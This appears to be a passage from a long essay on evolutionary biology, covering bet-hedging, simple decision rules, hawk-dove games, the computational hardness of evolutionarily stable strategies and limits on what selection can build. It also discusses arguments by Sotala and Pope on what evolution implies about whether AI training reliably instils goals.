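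Suppose an annual plant comes in two types. Type A leaves 4 offspring in a wet year and an average of 0.25 in a dry one. Type B leaves an average of 1.5 in either. If wet and dry years are equally common, A has the higher arithmetic mean, (4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.125. But over five wet years and five dry ones, in any order, A's numbers change by a factor of 4^5 × 0.25^5 = 1, while B's grow by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58.

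The growth of a line depends on the *geometric mean* of its yearly figures, because each generation multiplies the one before. Over two years, this is the square root of the product of the two figures, which is √(4 × 0.25) = 1 for A and 1.5 for B. A single year with no survivors makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other years are. *Short-term insurance versus long-term bet-hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* calls a genotype *bet-hedging* when it has a higher geometric mean at the expense of its arithmetic mean, as B does.

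The arithmetic mean still describes the average outcome. If each year is equally likely to be wet or dry, A's line multiplies by an average of about 1,900 over ten years, since 2.125^10 ≈ 1,877. But more than half of this average comes from the one case in 1,024 in which all ten years are wet. A finishes ahead of B only if at least seven of the ten years are wet, which has a probability of 17%. Over 100 years, A would need at least 65 wet years, which has a probability below 0.2%.

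If rain fell on some plants and missed others, A would grow faster. In a large population, about half the A plants would leave 4 offspring each year and half would leave 0.25, so the line would multiply by about 2.125 every year. Which type does better therefore depends on whether relatives experience the same chance events. McNamara (2000) classifies models of this kind by the type of chance involved and identifies those that dynamic programming alone can solve.

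A third genotype that produces a mixture of seeds can beat both types. If 30% of its seeds are A and 70% are B, it leaves 2.25 offspring in a wet year and 1.125 in a dry one, so its line multiplies by about 104 over the same ten years. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* explains that desert annuals hedge in a similar way by leaving some seeds dormant even in good conditions. The dormant seeds miss a good season, but they prevent a drought from killing the whole line.

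*An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* gives a more extreme example. Animals must nest either in a valley, where rain drowns all the young, or on a plateau, where the young die in hot sun. The weather is sunny 75% of the time. An individual's young always have the best chance of surviving in the valley, but a lineage that always nests there dies out the first time it rains. The lineage that grows fastest chooses the valley at random 75% of the time, so two identical animals in identical surroundings will sometimes make different choices.

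The usual definition of inclusive fitness does not specify how many generations to count. Type A has more offspring on average after one year, but B almost certainly leaves more descendants over a century. Growth and survival can also favor different behaviors. *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability* (2025) describes parents that divide their offspring between two habitats. In the richer habitat, a lineage multiplies by 1.2 in two years out of three and by 0.7 in the other, while in the stable habitat it always multiplies by 0.98. The arithmetic mean is highest when all the offspring go to the richer habitat, but the geometric mean is highest when about 80% do. The paper's further claim, stated in its title, is that the geometric mean does not track a lineage's chance of long-term survival. Specifying a time span adds only a few words to the definition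 of fitness but can reverse the ranking of behaviors.

### Simple rules in a structured world

Behavior that varies with the circumstances may still come from a simple policy. Herbert Simon, who studied human and machine problem-solving, illustrated this in *The Psychology of Thinking* with an ant walking home across a beach. The ant climbs a steep slope at an angle, goes around a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but Simon attributes that complexity to the surface of the beach. He suggests that a machine of the ant's size would take a similar path if it followed a few simple rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going around anything it can't cross.

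Simon calls this an empirical hypothesis, and the ant he describes is far from optimal. It knows roughly where home is but deals with each obstacle only on reaching it, so an experimenter could easily lead it into a long detour. To always take the shortest path, the ant would need a map of the beach or a way to explore it in advance. Simon extends the hypothesis to human thinking, but people look simple in his account partly because he counts much of their memory as part of the environment.

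How much an animal loses by following a simple rule depends on how regular its surroundings are. Fawcett, Fallenstein, Houston, McNamara and colleagues argue in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* that selection tends to produce rules that fall short of the optimum but perform well in the situations an animal usually meets. Food often comes in clumps, for example, so an animal that has just found some can do well by searching nearby. The noisy miner, an Australian bird, uses different rules for different foods. It keeps moving when it hunts insects, which hide and move about, but relies on remembered locations when it looks for nectar, because flowers stay put.

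An animal can also use the state of its body in place of much calculation. *Trust your gut* (2018) models a forager that can die of starvation or predation while its food supply switches between good and bad conditions. Perfect statistical inference would require updating the probability of good conditions after every success or failure. Because the forager's fat reserves reflect its past meals, it can instead use them as a sign of how plentiful food has been. This works almost as well and requires no separate record of those meals.

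Researchers have found similar results for other tasks. *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules* (2025) reports that many simple fixed rules for finding a target in a scene perform about as well as the best possible rule. Two observers can therefore be equally accurate with different rules, and evolution has several solutions that are easy to find. In *Approximating Optimal Behavioural Strategies Down to Rules-of-Thumb*, Rands (2011) simulated pairs of animals in a foraging game whose optimal solution is complicated. The pairs followed a much simpler approximation of that solution, but their behavior was still complex.

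Mangel still expects state-dependent theory to be a powerful tool, but he thinks it unlikely that organisms do dynamic programming in their brains. Dynamic programming also requires too much computing power in very complex environments, so Frankenhuis et al. (2019) propose using reinforcement learning, a family of methods that improve behavior through trial and reward, to study simple rules in those environments. The computing limit also restricts the evidence for rules of thumb, because researchers can show that a rule is nearly optimal only where they can calculate the optimum, and those cases are much simpler than an animal's whole life.

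### Where simple rules fail

A rule that suits one environment can produce poor choices in another. In laboratory tests, birds, insects and fish prefer a food source they learned about while hungry, even when the alternative is equally good or better. Fawcett and colleagues explain how this preference could have evolved. If conditions change slowly between rich and poor, an animal with low reserves is probably in a poor period, when choosing the right food matters most. Giving extra weight to food eaten while hungry then helps the animal in the wild, but it leads to poor choices in a laboratory where hunger doesn't indicate how rich the environment is. Fawcett and colleagues caution that one adaptive explanation for a bias does not rule out other explanations, such as limits on the underlying mechanisms.

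Biologists who predict behavior by calculating the best act in each situation assume that an animal's psychology lets it perform that act. Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau (2013), in *Exposing the behavioral gambit*, called this assumption the behavioral gambit and argued that it is sometimes wrong. Animals adjust much of their behavior through learning, and a learning rule that works well overall can still produce the wrong act in a particular case. They recommend assuming that selection shapes the mechanism behind behavior instead of each separate act.

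Even a short rule has to fit its environment. In the plant example, the best share of A seeds is 30% when half the years are wet and 48% when six years in ten are wet. The rule is equally short in both cases, but in the wetter environment, plants that kept the 30% share would multiply more slowly than plants with a 48% share.

The fittest behavior can also depend on patterns that an animal cannot observe directly. Fawcett and colleagues describe an animal that must survive many days before it can breed, without knowing how many predators are about. If the number of predators changes independently from day to day, the animal should be as cautious as the average danger warrants. If the number stays the same throughout, either very high or low, the animal should behave as if predators are few, because its caution affects its chances only in that case. When there are many predators, it will almost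 certainly die however careful it is.

For a single task in familiar surroundings, most of the complexity can lie in the surroundings, and a short rule with well-chosen parameters can achieve nearly all the available fitness. A whole life includes many such tasks, and nobody has measured the combined length of the rules they require. The policy that is optimal in every situation may be far more complicated than any animal's. If conditions changed too often for selection to adjust the parameters, an animal would have to work them out itself. It would inherit a shorter list of rules but need more time for learning and computation.

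## How the behavior of others alters the fittest behavior

An animal's best behavior often depends on what other animals do. Biologists call a behavior's payoff *frequency-dependent* when it changes with how common that behavior and its alternatives are. When a successful behavior spreads, its spread changes its payoff, whereas a bird that gambles on a risky patch doesn't change the weather for other birds.

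### Hawks and doves

In the standard example, two animals of the same species meet over a resource worth 2 extra offspring. A "hawk" always fights for it, and a "dove" retreats if the other animal attacks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the resource or suffering an injury that reduces its offspring by 4, so each averages (2 − 4)/2 = −1. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole resource. Two doves share it and get 1 each.

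| Behavior | Payoff against a hawk | Payoff against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Let *p* be the share of hawks in a population where animals meet at random. A hawk gains −*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 3*p* on average, and a dove gains 1 − *p*. At 40% hawks, a hawk gains 0.8 and a dove 0.6, so hawks become more common. At 60%, a hawk gains 0.2 and a dove 0.4, so hawks become rarer. The population settles at half hawks and half doves, where both gain 0.5. If the loser of a fight lost 8 instead of 4, the population would settle at a quarter hawks.

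In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the *evolutionarily stable strategy* (ESS), a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once it is common. *The Exact Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (Conitzer, 2018) gives the formal definition and applies it to this game. Invaders fail if they earn less against residents than residents earn against each other. If those payoffs are equal, invaders still fail if residents earn more against invaders than invaders earn against each other. Encounters with invaders are rare, so they matter only as a tie-breaker.

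The ESS in this game is to act as a hawk half the time. Every strategy earns 0.5 against it, so it resists invasion only if a resident earns more against an invader than the invader earns against its own kind. An invader that always fights earns −1 against its own kind, while a resident earns −0.5 against that invader. An invader that never fights earns 1 against its own kind, while a resident earns 1.5 against it. If the invader acts as a hawk with probability *p*, the resident's advantage is 2(*p* − 1/2)², which is positive unless *p* is one-half.

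The fittest behavior in this game depends on the mix of hawks and doves in the population. A hawk among doves earns twice as much as they do. When most of the others are hawks, a dove avoids the injuries that reduce the hawks' number of offspring. At the stable mixture, hawks and doves do equally well.

Selection also does not always raise average fitness. The average payoff in a population with a share *p* of hawks is 1 − 2*p*², which falls from 1 when all are doves to 0.5 at the stable mixture. Every individual would do better if none fought, but the first hawk in a population of doves would get 2, so its descendants would spread.

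Lehmann and Rousset (2014) show in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization* that average fecundity, the number of offspring produced before competition reduces it, can fall among relatives even as selection follows Hamilton's rule. Suppose a mutation raises its bearer's fecundity by 10% and lowers a neighbor's by 30%, and the two are related by one-quarter. Weighted by relatedness, the harm is 7.5%, which is less than the 10% gain, so the mutation spreads. Once every animal carries it, each one's fecundity is 20% lower than before.

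### Whether individuals maximize anything

Even if selection lowers the population's average fitness, each individual might still be doing the best it can by some measure. Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, gave what he called the first fully explicit argument that this measure is inclusive fitness. He connected the equations biologists use to track gene frequencies with the mathematics of an agent choosing the best available action. He concluded that selection always changes gene frequencies in the direction of greater inclusive fitness, and that if a population has reached an equilibrium where no possible mutation can spread, each individual acts as if maximizing its inclusive fitness. The agent in his proof starts with correct probabilities and updates them perfectly as information arrives.

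Grafen's argument excludes frequency dependence. It also assumes that social effects are *additive*, meaning that an animal's number of offspring is a baseline plus a separate contribution from each act. He acknowledges that additivity is not realistic in general, and says biologists have not adequately worked out how to define inclusive fitness under frequency dependence. The hawk–dove game violates both conditions. An animal that switches from hawk to dove gives its opponent 1 extra offspring if the opponent is a dove, but 3 if the opponent is a hawk.

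*Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) compares the outcome of selection in a two-player game with the choices of rational players who maximize a specified quantity, meaning that each chooses the best response to the other's choice. In an additive game of helping, players who value their own payoff plus *r* times their partner's will help exactly when helping satisfies Hamilton's rule. Maximizing inclusive fitness no longer matches the outcome of selection when two helpers together produce more or less than the sum of their separate contributions.

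The same failure appears in hawk–dove if the opponents are half-siblings, with *r* = 1/4. Suppose a quarter of an animal's opponents share its behavior by descent, and the rest come from the population at random. Then:

- A hawk earns 1/4 × (−1) + 3/4 × (2 − 3*p*) = 1.25 − 2.25*p*.
- A dove earns 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × (1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.75*p*.

Hawks and doves have the same expected number of extra offspring when the share of hawks is one-sixth, so selection produces about 17% hawks. Rational players who valued their own payoff plus a quarter of their opponent's would settle at 30% hawks. In a real population with 30% hawks, a hawk would have 0.575 extra offspring and a dove 0.775, so selection would favor doves until the share of hawks fell to one-sixth.

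Okasha and Martens found that another quantity, which Grafen proposed in 1979, does match the outcome of selection. It is *r* times the payoff an animal would get if its opponent made the same choice, plus (1 − *r*) times the payoff it actually gets. Players who maximize this quantity in the half-sibling game settle at one-sixth hawks. An objective that uses this quantity is about as long as one that uses inclusive fitness. Okasha and Martens leave open whether the quantity still matches the outcome of selection with more players, more realistic genetics, or relatedness that changes as the population evolves.

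Lehmann and Rousset examined behavior that varies by degrees. In one of their models, an animal sacrifices itself with probability *z*, and a survivor's fecundity rises in proportion to its neighbor's willingness to do so, at a rate *a*. These effects are not additive, because help is worthless to an animal that has already sacrificed itself. With relatedness *R*, selection moves the population toward the value of *z* that maximizes

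log(1 − *z*) + *R* log(1 + *az*).

(The printed formula has a minus sign before log(1 − *z*), which is inconsistent with the paper's optimum.) For full siblings and *a* = 5, the best value is *z* = 0.2, which gives an average fecundity of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 times the baseline. A population with *z* = 0.4 would average 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 times the baseline, but selection would reduce its level of sacrifice.

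In a sense, then, selection maximizes a quantity here, which Lehmann and Rousset construct by adding up the force of selection over successive values of the trait. In the additive case, it is the benefit times relatedness, minus the cost. In the self-sacrifice model, it contains two logarithms, neither of which corresponds to a recognizable part of an animal's reproduction. They consider it formally correct to say that the animals maximize this expression, but unhelpful for understanding them. In all the cases they study, Hamilton's inclusive fitness effect still gives the direction of selection, even when individuals do not maximize inclusive fitness.

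Lehmann and Rousset also dispute part of Grafen's proof, although they say they may not fully understand his claims. Hamilton's reasoning requires relatives who share the relevant gene to change their behavior too. As Lehmann and Rousset read the proof, Grafen changes only one individual's behavior, which leaves out the effects on relatives that inclusive fitness should include.

### When selection has a fixed target

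Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When does evolution optimize?*, give an exact condition for selection to maximize a fixed quantity. Let ρ(*X*, *E*) be the growth rate of a type with strategy *X* in environment *E*. There must be a score ψ for strategies and a score φ for environments such that

sign of ρ(*X*, *E*) = sign of [ψ(*X*) + φ(*E*)].

When the environment adds the same amount to every type's score, a type spreads if the sum is positive and declines if it is negative. The environment can make life easier or harder for every type, but it can't change which strategy has the highest score. For example, if animals affect each other only by eating from the same food supply, the type that can survive on the least food will displace the others, because it can still grow when food is too scarce for them.

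In the hawk–dove example, no formula, however complicated, can give each behavior a fixed score that always ranks the increasing behavior higher. Hawks would need the higher score when they make up less than half the population, because they then increase while doves decline, but doves would need it when hawks make up more than half.

Biologists can still look for a strategy that does best in the conditions it creates. Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011), in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, describe the usual calculation:

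1. For each possible environment, find the strategy that grows fastest in it.
2. For each strategy, find the environment that results when the whole population uses it.
3. Look for a strategy that is the best response to the environment it produces.

The program that tries every policy can find the fittest behavior for one environment, in which the composition of the population is known. That behavior may stop being the fittest once many animals adopt it and so change that composition.

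How often this matters in nature is less clear. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) say that evolution rarely optimizes, and they cite frequency dependence as one reason. Gyllenberg and colleagues say that calculations that ignore the feedback still appear to work rather well. Lehmann and Rousset consider a fixed target plausible for traits such as the eye and the swim bladder, whose usefulness depends mainly on the physical world. They consider it less plausible for interactions among members of the same species, because these often lead to conflict and overuse of resources.

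The limits of maximization are part of a wider dispute about inclusive fitness. In *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013) argue that inclusive fitness exists for only a small subset of evolutionary processes, because most social effects are not additive, and that evolution does not in general maximize it or any other quantity. More than 100 researchers had earlier signed a statement calling inclusive fitness as general as natural selection. Their claim relies on using linear regression to calculate the costs and benefits in Hamilton's rule, which makes the rule hold for any change in gene frequency. Allen and colleagues object that costs and benefits calculated from a known outcome neither predict nor explain it. For example, an animal that merely seeks out successful partners would count as helping them, because its partners have many offspring. Okasha and Martens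 point out that even a fully general version of Hamilton's rule does not imply that individuals maximize inclusive fitness, so the defenders could be right about the rule even if the critics are right about maximization.

### The difficulty of finding a stable strategy

Some games have no ESS. Etessami and Lochbihler, in *The Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, give rock-paper-scissors as an example. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a tie scores 0. The only candidate is to play each option a third of the time. An invader that always plays rock averages 0 against both residents and other invaders, and residents average 0 against it, so selection does not remove it. If both players lost points in a tie, the mixture would be stable, because invaders that always played rock would lose points whenever they met each other. Allen and colleagues cite models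 and experiments in which frequency dependence produces endless cycles or chaos instead of a settled population.

A computer can decide whether a game has an ESS from a table of payoffs for every pair of strategies. With two strategies, this takes a few lines of algebra, but the time needed can grow rapidly as the table gets larger. Etessami and Lochbihler showed this in 2008 by translating a known hard problem, determining whether a network of people contains a group of *k* who all know each other, into a question about an ESS. Their game has one strategy for each person and three extra strategies, and its payoffs ensure that only one of the extra strategies could be an ESS. A mixture of other strategies can invade it exactly when the network contains such a group. A fast method for deciding whether a game has an ESS could therefore also detect these groups, and nobody has found a method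 that does so quickly on every network.

Conitzer then determined exactly how hard it is to decide whether a game has an ESS. He compares an ESS with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. Some Nash equilibria are hard to find, but a proposed one is easy to check by calculating what each alternative would earn. Even checking a proposed ESS can be hard, because infinitely many mixtures might invade it. Deciding whether an ESS exists means deciding whether some strategy defeats every possible invader.

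Computer scientists place questions of the form "is there an *x* that works against every *y*?" in the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*. Conitzer proved that the ESS question is complete for this level, meaning that it belongs there and that a computer can quickly translate every other question in the level into a question about whether some game has an ESS. A fast method for deciding whether a game has an ESS would therefore give a fast way to solve all of them, including every NP-complete problem. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

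Avramopoulos (2015), in *On the computational complexity of evolution*, proved that checking a proposed ESS remains hard even without conflict between the players, when both always receive the same payoff. The problem is probably harder when more animals interact. Blanc and Hansen (2022), in *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, showed that any method for finding an ESS with five players could also solve very general problems about equations in real numbers, which they consider likely to be harder than the two-player question.

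These worst-case theorems show that finding an ESS is hard in some games, but they don't show that animals play those games. Conitzer notes that an ESS may be quick to find in most games that arise in practice. An individual animal also has an easier task. If it knows how common each strategy is, it can find a best response by averaging each row of the payoff table, without working out where the population will settle.

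If the ESS problem is as hard as most computer scientists believe, and a computer can efficiently simulate how populations evolve, then some populations must take extremely long to reach an ESS, or never reach one, even when one exists. If every such population reached an ESS quickly, a computer could find the ESS quickly by running the simulation. Conitzer finds this somewhat ironic, because biologists often use the ESS to model the outcome of a simple process.

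The hardness concerns computing time and has little to do with description length. Etessami and Lochbihler mention an existing algorithm that lists every ESS of a game. Describing the first ESS on that list takes at most a constant number of bits more than describing the payoff table, by the same reasoning as the bound on policy complexity.

### Opponents that adapt

In *coevolution*, two or more species evolve in response to each other. Suppose a prey animal can hide in the grass or in a burrow, and a predator has time to search only one. If most of the prey hide in the grass, selection favors predators that search there. This favors prey that use burrows, and then predators that dig. Each species' objective stays the same, but its fittest behavior keeps changing. Gyllenberg and colleagues state the general principle that the types now living help determine the environment in which selection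 takes place.

An agent's environment includes the policies of all the other agents, so coevolution can make the description of that environment much longer. Unlike a perfect chess opponent, evolved opponents take many bits to describe, because many of their habits, senses and blind spots result from chance mutations and past conditions that no short rule can reproduce. A program would need much of this detail to predict how a particular predator will hunt. A description that covers many generations also has to include changes in the opponents, and every unpredictable change adds bits. A longer description of the environment raises the upper limit on the complexity of the best policy.

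An animal that inherits detailed responses to today's predators may do badly against those predators' descendants. Selection can replace those responses over generations, or it can favor animals that use time and computation to learn what their opponents are doing. Members of the same species also adapt to each other, sometimes within a single lifetime. An animal known to be willing to fight can deter a rival before any contest begins.

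A more complicated opponent does not always require a more complicated policy. If two hiding places are equally safe and a predator can search them equally well, a prey animal can choose between them at random with equal probability. The predator then finds it half the time, no matter how the predator searches or how many bits it would take to describe the predator. If a particular predator searches the grass 80% of the time, a prey animal that knows this can always use the burrow and be found only 20% of the time. This works only while the predator keeps its habit. If the predator notices and starts searching the burrow instead, choosing at random is safer.

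## What selection rewards and how much it can build

The formula for inclusive fitness gives a score to any behavior, including behavior that no animal has ever shown. But selection can make a variant more common only if that variant already exists and leaves more copies than the alternatives present in the same place at the same time.

### Fitness as a measure of selection

Suppose a pale peppered moth has 300 offspring, of which 1% survive to breed, so its fitness is 3. In a sooty city, a gene for dark wings hides moths from birds and raises survival to 1.33%, for a fitness of 4. If pale and dark moths start in equal numbers, 88% are dark after seven generations, because the ratio of dark to pale moths is then (4/3)^7, or about 7.5. When the air clears, birds spot the dark moths more easily and the advantage reverses.

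Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, used the moths in 2023 to argue that fitness measures how strongly selection favors a trait and is not the target of selection. He imagines a breeder who wants pale moths and starts with 100, in which 60% of the color genes are the pale version. The breeder mates all 36 of the pale moths, three-quarters of the 48 intermediate ones and half of the 16 dark ones. If each passes on 100 color genes, each copy of the pale version leaves an average of 45 copies and each copy of the dark version leaves 32.5. The pale version's share rises to 67.5%. The arithmetic would be the same if birds did the selecting. Sotala finds it odd to say that the breeder optimized the moths for fitness, because the breeder selected for color, and any other trait the breeder selected for would also have had the higher fitness.

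He infers that an AI in training differs from an evolving lineage because a developer can reward the same thing throughout, whereas selection favored pale wings, then dark wings, then pale wings again. He also argues that people still want most of what selection favored in their ancestors, such as having children and looking after them. Training an AI to care about human values would then be like selecting people to care about their children, which worked fairly well.

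A commenter replied that although the favored wing color changes, each color is favored for the same reason. Dark wings spread in a sooty city only because they help moths survive and reproduce there, whereas a breeder could choose a color at random. The commenter added that favored behavior also changes in AI training when a system plays against other learners. A tactic in the board game Go may win until opponents learn to counter it, but the program is rewarded for winning throughout.

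Sotala answered with the example of bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote. Making both helps while most rivals are vulnerable. Once every survivor is immune, making the toxin wastes energy. After the toxin disappears, making the antidote wastes energy too, and losing it leaves the population vulnerable again. He compared this to rewarding a Go program for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. The comparison fails if the objective is the number of descendants, because that objective stays the same while the best policy reverses. Another commenter pointed out that a single rule can cover such reversals, as in animals that grow long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat. A rule extended to every possible environment would be the optimal policy for fitness. But a lineage that never leaves the cold tends to lose the ability to grow short fur.

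The reply is right that fitness explains the whole series of changes, and a biologist who ignored it could not predict which color soot would favor. Sotala is right that selection acted on dark and pale moths, none of which aimed at fitness. His inference about AI is weaker. A constant reward removes one source of mismatch, but the courier came to like the ring road even though the score was constant. Sotala accepts that a trained goal may not carry over to a new setting, but he denies that human history shows the resulting behavior will be unrecognizable.

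### Learning within a lifetime

Quintin Pope argues that selection could not have favored humans who valued inclusive fitness, because selection requires variation in a trait and ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, so none of them could value it more than another did.

Pope also argues that genes shape a person's values only indirectly. They build reward circuitry, which makes sugar pleasant and injury painful, and set the rules by which experience changes the brain. Learning then produces the values. Given a person's reward circuitry, learning rules and experiences, selection has no further influence on that person's values.

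The neuroscientific account behind this is a proposal, though a developed one. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out much like an untrained neural network, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies the goals and rewards. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* places the learning in areas such as the cortex, and the evolved reflexes in areas such as the hypothalamus and brainstem.

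Learning within a lifetime runs much faster than selection. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Each brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that selection takes one step. In most species, everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Humans pass some of it on through culture, and Pope calculates that if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. These figures are rough, since nobody has shown that one brain update achieves as much as one generation of selection across a population.

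Pope concludes that a person learning from rewards is a better model of AI training than an evolving species, because training adjusts the system that acts, whereas selection adjusts only the machinery that later learns. A defender of the argument from evolution can reply that selection controlled the rewards and still produced rewards for sugar and affection instead of fitness. Who is right then depends on whether selection could have built a reward for fitness, and whether that reward would have done better than the ones it built.

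### Bits per generation

We can derive some limits on what selection can build by counting bits. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure genetic information by how far selection shifts the likely results of evolution from what mutation and chance alone would produce. If the four DNA letters would otherwise be equally likely at a site, selection adds two bits by fixing one of them, so fixing ten such sites adds 20 bits.

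Selection gains this information through differences in reproduction. Suppose half a population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average. Whether an individual reproduces is a yes-or-no question, so these differences amount to one bit per generation. Motoo Kimura in 1961 and R. P. Worden in 1995 argued that selection cannot gain more bits than the differences in reproduction provide, which would limit this population to a gain of one bit per generation.

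*On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* credits the physicist David MacKay with showing that selection gains information faster when parents' genes recombine than when mothers reproduce alone. In MacKay's model, a genome has *G* sites, each either right or wrong, and fitness is the number of right ones. A population gains about one right site per generation without recombination, but can gain on the order of √*G* with it.

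The square root comes from the variation among genomes. In a genome with a million sites, each right with probability one-half, the number of right sites typically differs from the average by about 500, which is half of √*G*. If only the better half of the population breeds, the parents average about 400 more right sites than the population as a whole. Recombination then shuffles their genes, so the offspring vary about as much as before and selection can repeat the gain. Without recombination, the descendants of a few good genomes take over, and further progress depends on new mutations. Good mutations in separate lines can't combine, so most disappear when their lines die out.

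Hledík and colleagues proved a general limit:

bits gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*.

*N* is the population size and *C* is the cost of selection, which is one bit in the example where half the population leaves no offspring. The factor *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection affects the choice of both parents. The limit is about *N* times larger than Worden's because selection can shift the odds separately at each birth. Selection comes close to the limit only when it is weak at each site. If a useful gene spreads through the whole population in a single generation, selection gains one bit per unit of cost, as in the older theory.

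Hledík and colleagues illustrate the limit with round numbers for humans. With *N* = 10,000, *k* = 2 and *C* = 0.03, selection could add 600 bits per generation, or 600 million in a million generations. With the same *C*, the older limit would allow 30,000 bits over that period. They think it unlikely that selection added 600 million bits, because some selection was strong and therefore inefficient, and changes in its direction would have undone earlier gains.

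Selection also has to keep removing harmful mutations to preserve what it has built. According to early theory, the number of sites it could maintain was at most about one divided by the mutation rate. Humans have roughly one mutation per 100 million sites per generation, which gives a limit of about 100 million sites. Hledík and colleagues show that weak selection with recombination could in principle maintain far more, enough that genome size becomes the tighter limit.

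### Genes and synapses

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Less than 15% of the genome is under detectable selection, although the rest may also contain information spread thinly over many sites. By a common estimate, a human brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which its cells signal to each other.

| Quantity | Bits |
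|---|---|
| A two-sentence definition of inclusive fitness, stored as 300 characters of text | 2,400 |
| Most that selection adds in a million generations, older limit | 30,000 |
| Most that selection adds in a million generations, Hledík and colleagues | 600 million |
| Capacity of the human genome | 6 billion |
| One bit for each synapse in a brain | 100 trillion |

Storing one bit per synapse, enough to mark it as strong or weak, would take about 17,000 times the capacity of the genome. Listing which cells each synapse connects would take even more, since identifying one of the brain's roughly 86 billion nerve cells takes about 36 bits.

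The genome doesn't need a separate entry for each synapse, because a short program can print a very long pattern. One growth rule that connects neighboring cells in the eye to neighboring cells in the brain can wire millions of cells. The number of synapses therefore rules out only innate wiring that has no short description. Genes can specify the layout of the brain, reflexes, drives, learning rules and a tendency to attend to some things more than others. They can't also contain the words of a language, the faces of a band's members or the position of every water hole. A brain has to learn these, and most of them would be out of date within a few generations if genes encoded them.

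The genome could hold the sentence that defines inclusive fitness many times over, so its length did not keep it out. But the sentence is useful only to a reader who already knows what offspring and relatives are. To build in the goal, the genome would have to encode those concepts, or a way to recognize them among the concepts a brain learns. Nobody has estimated how many bits that would take.

Ready-made rules can reduce how much a brain has to compute, but evolution has to find those rules first. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* examines theories in which people act well because evolution gave them suitable shortcuts. It concludes that no algorithm, including a randomized one like evolution, can reliably find those shortcuts with a reasonable amount of computation. Selecting for a general ability to solve problems is tractable for evolution,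 because the brain then does the difficult computation.

### Peaks out of reach

A population may never evolve a design even if its genome is large enough to encode it. Biologists picture the search as a climb over a *fitness landscape*, in which each possible genome's height is its fitness and its neighbors are the genomes one mutation away. A population climbs when a fitter neighbor replaces the current genome, and it stops at a *local peak*, where no single mutation helps. If each of *n* sites has one version that is always better, the climb takes at most *n* steps.

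Climbs take longer when the value of one mutation depends on others. A mutation might be harmful at first, become useful after a second mutation, and become harmful again after a third. The population may then have to gain a mutation to reach another, then lose it later. If many sites switch back and forth like this, the climb can take far more than *n* steps.

In a 2019 paper in *Genetics*, Artem Kaznatcheev studied how hard it can be for evolution to reach a fitness peak. The University of Oxford's summary, *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, explains that interactions between genes make peaks harder to find, and that on hard landscapes no evolutionary process finds even a local peak in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of sites. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) adds that some of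 the paper's hard landscapes have only one peak. Even on these, a population that always takes the most beneficial mutation available cannot reach the peak in polynomial time.

Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, had already proved three related results:

- In some landscapes where each site's contribution to fitness depends on two other sites, every uphill path from certain starting genomes takes a number of steps exponential in *n*. This needs no unproved assumption.
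- No process that runs in polynomial time, even one with sex, large populations and random drift, can find a local peak on every landscape of this kind. This depends on a conjecture that most computer scientists accept, that some local search problems have no fast solution.
- Some landscapes with a single peak have an uphill path of at most *n* steps from every genome, but a population that takes beneficial mutations at random will almost certainly miss it. The expected number of steps grows like *e* raised to a multiple of the cube root of *n*. If the multiple were 1, a thousand sites would take about 22,000 steps and a million sites about 10^43.

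The theorems assume a fixed landscape, which excludes frequency dependence and changes in the weather. Kaznatcheev considers that assumption reasonable only over short to moderate periods. The theorems also concern the worst case, so they show that hard landscapes exist but not that real organisms evolve on them. At the time of his paper, biologists had mapped complete landscapes for only a handful of sites, too few to tell whether real organisms do.

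How quickly adaptation proceeds depends on the landscape. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) found in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* that adaptation takes exponential time on many landscapes, even when they slope broadly toward the target. But *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter* (2026) proves that climbing is fast when every interaction involves at least one of a small set of sites. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* leaves open how much the length of the climb matters in nature.

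If human ancestors never reached a fitness peak, they may have lacked some traits because selection had not yet found them. The theorems don't show that a desire for fitness was one of these traits, because they don't establish whether it would have been an improvement.

The best direct evidence on long climbs comes from *E. coli* that biologists kept in constant conditions for more than 50,000 generations. The bacteria were still becoming fitter, which suggests they had not reached a peak. But as Kaznatcheev acknowledges, they may instead have been crossing small valleys from one easily reached peak to the next.

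## Why selection favored substitute goals over fitness itself

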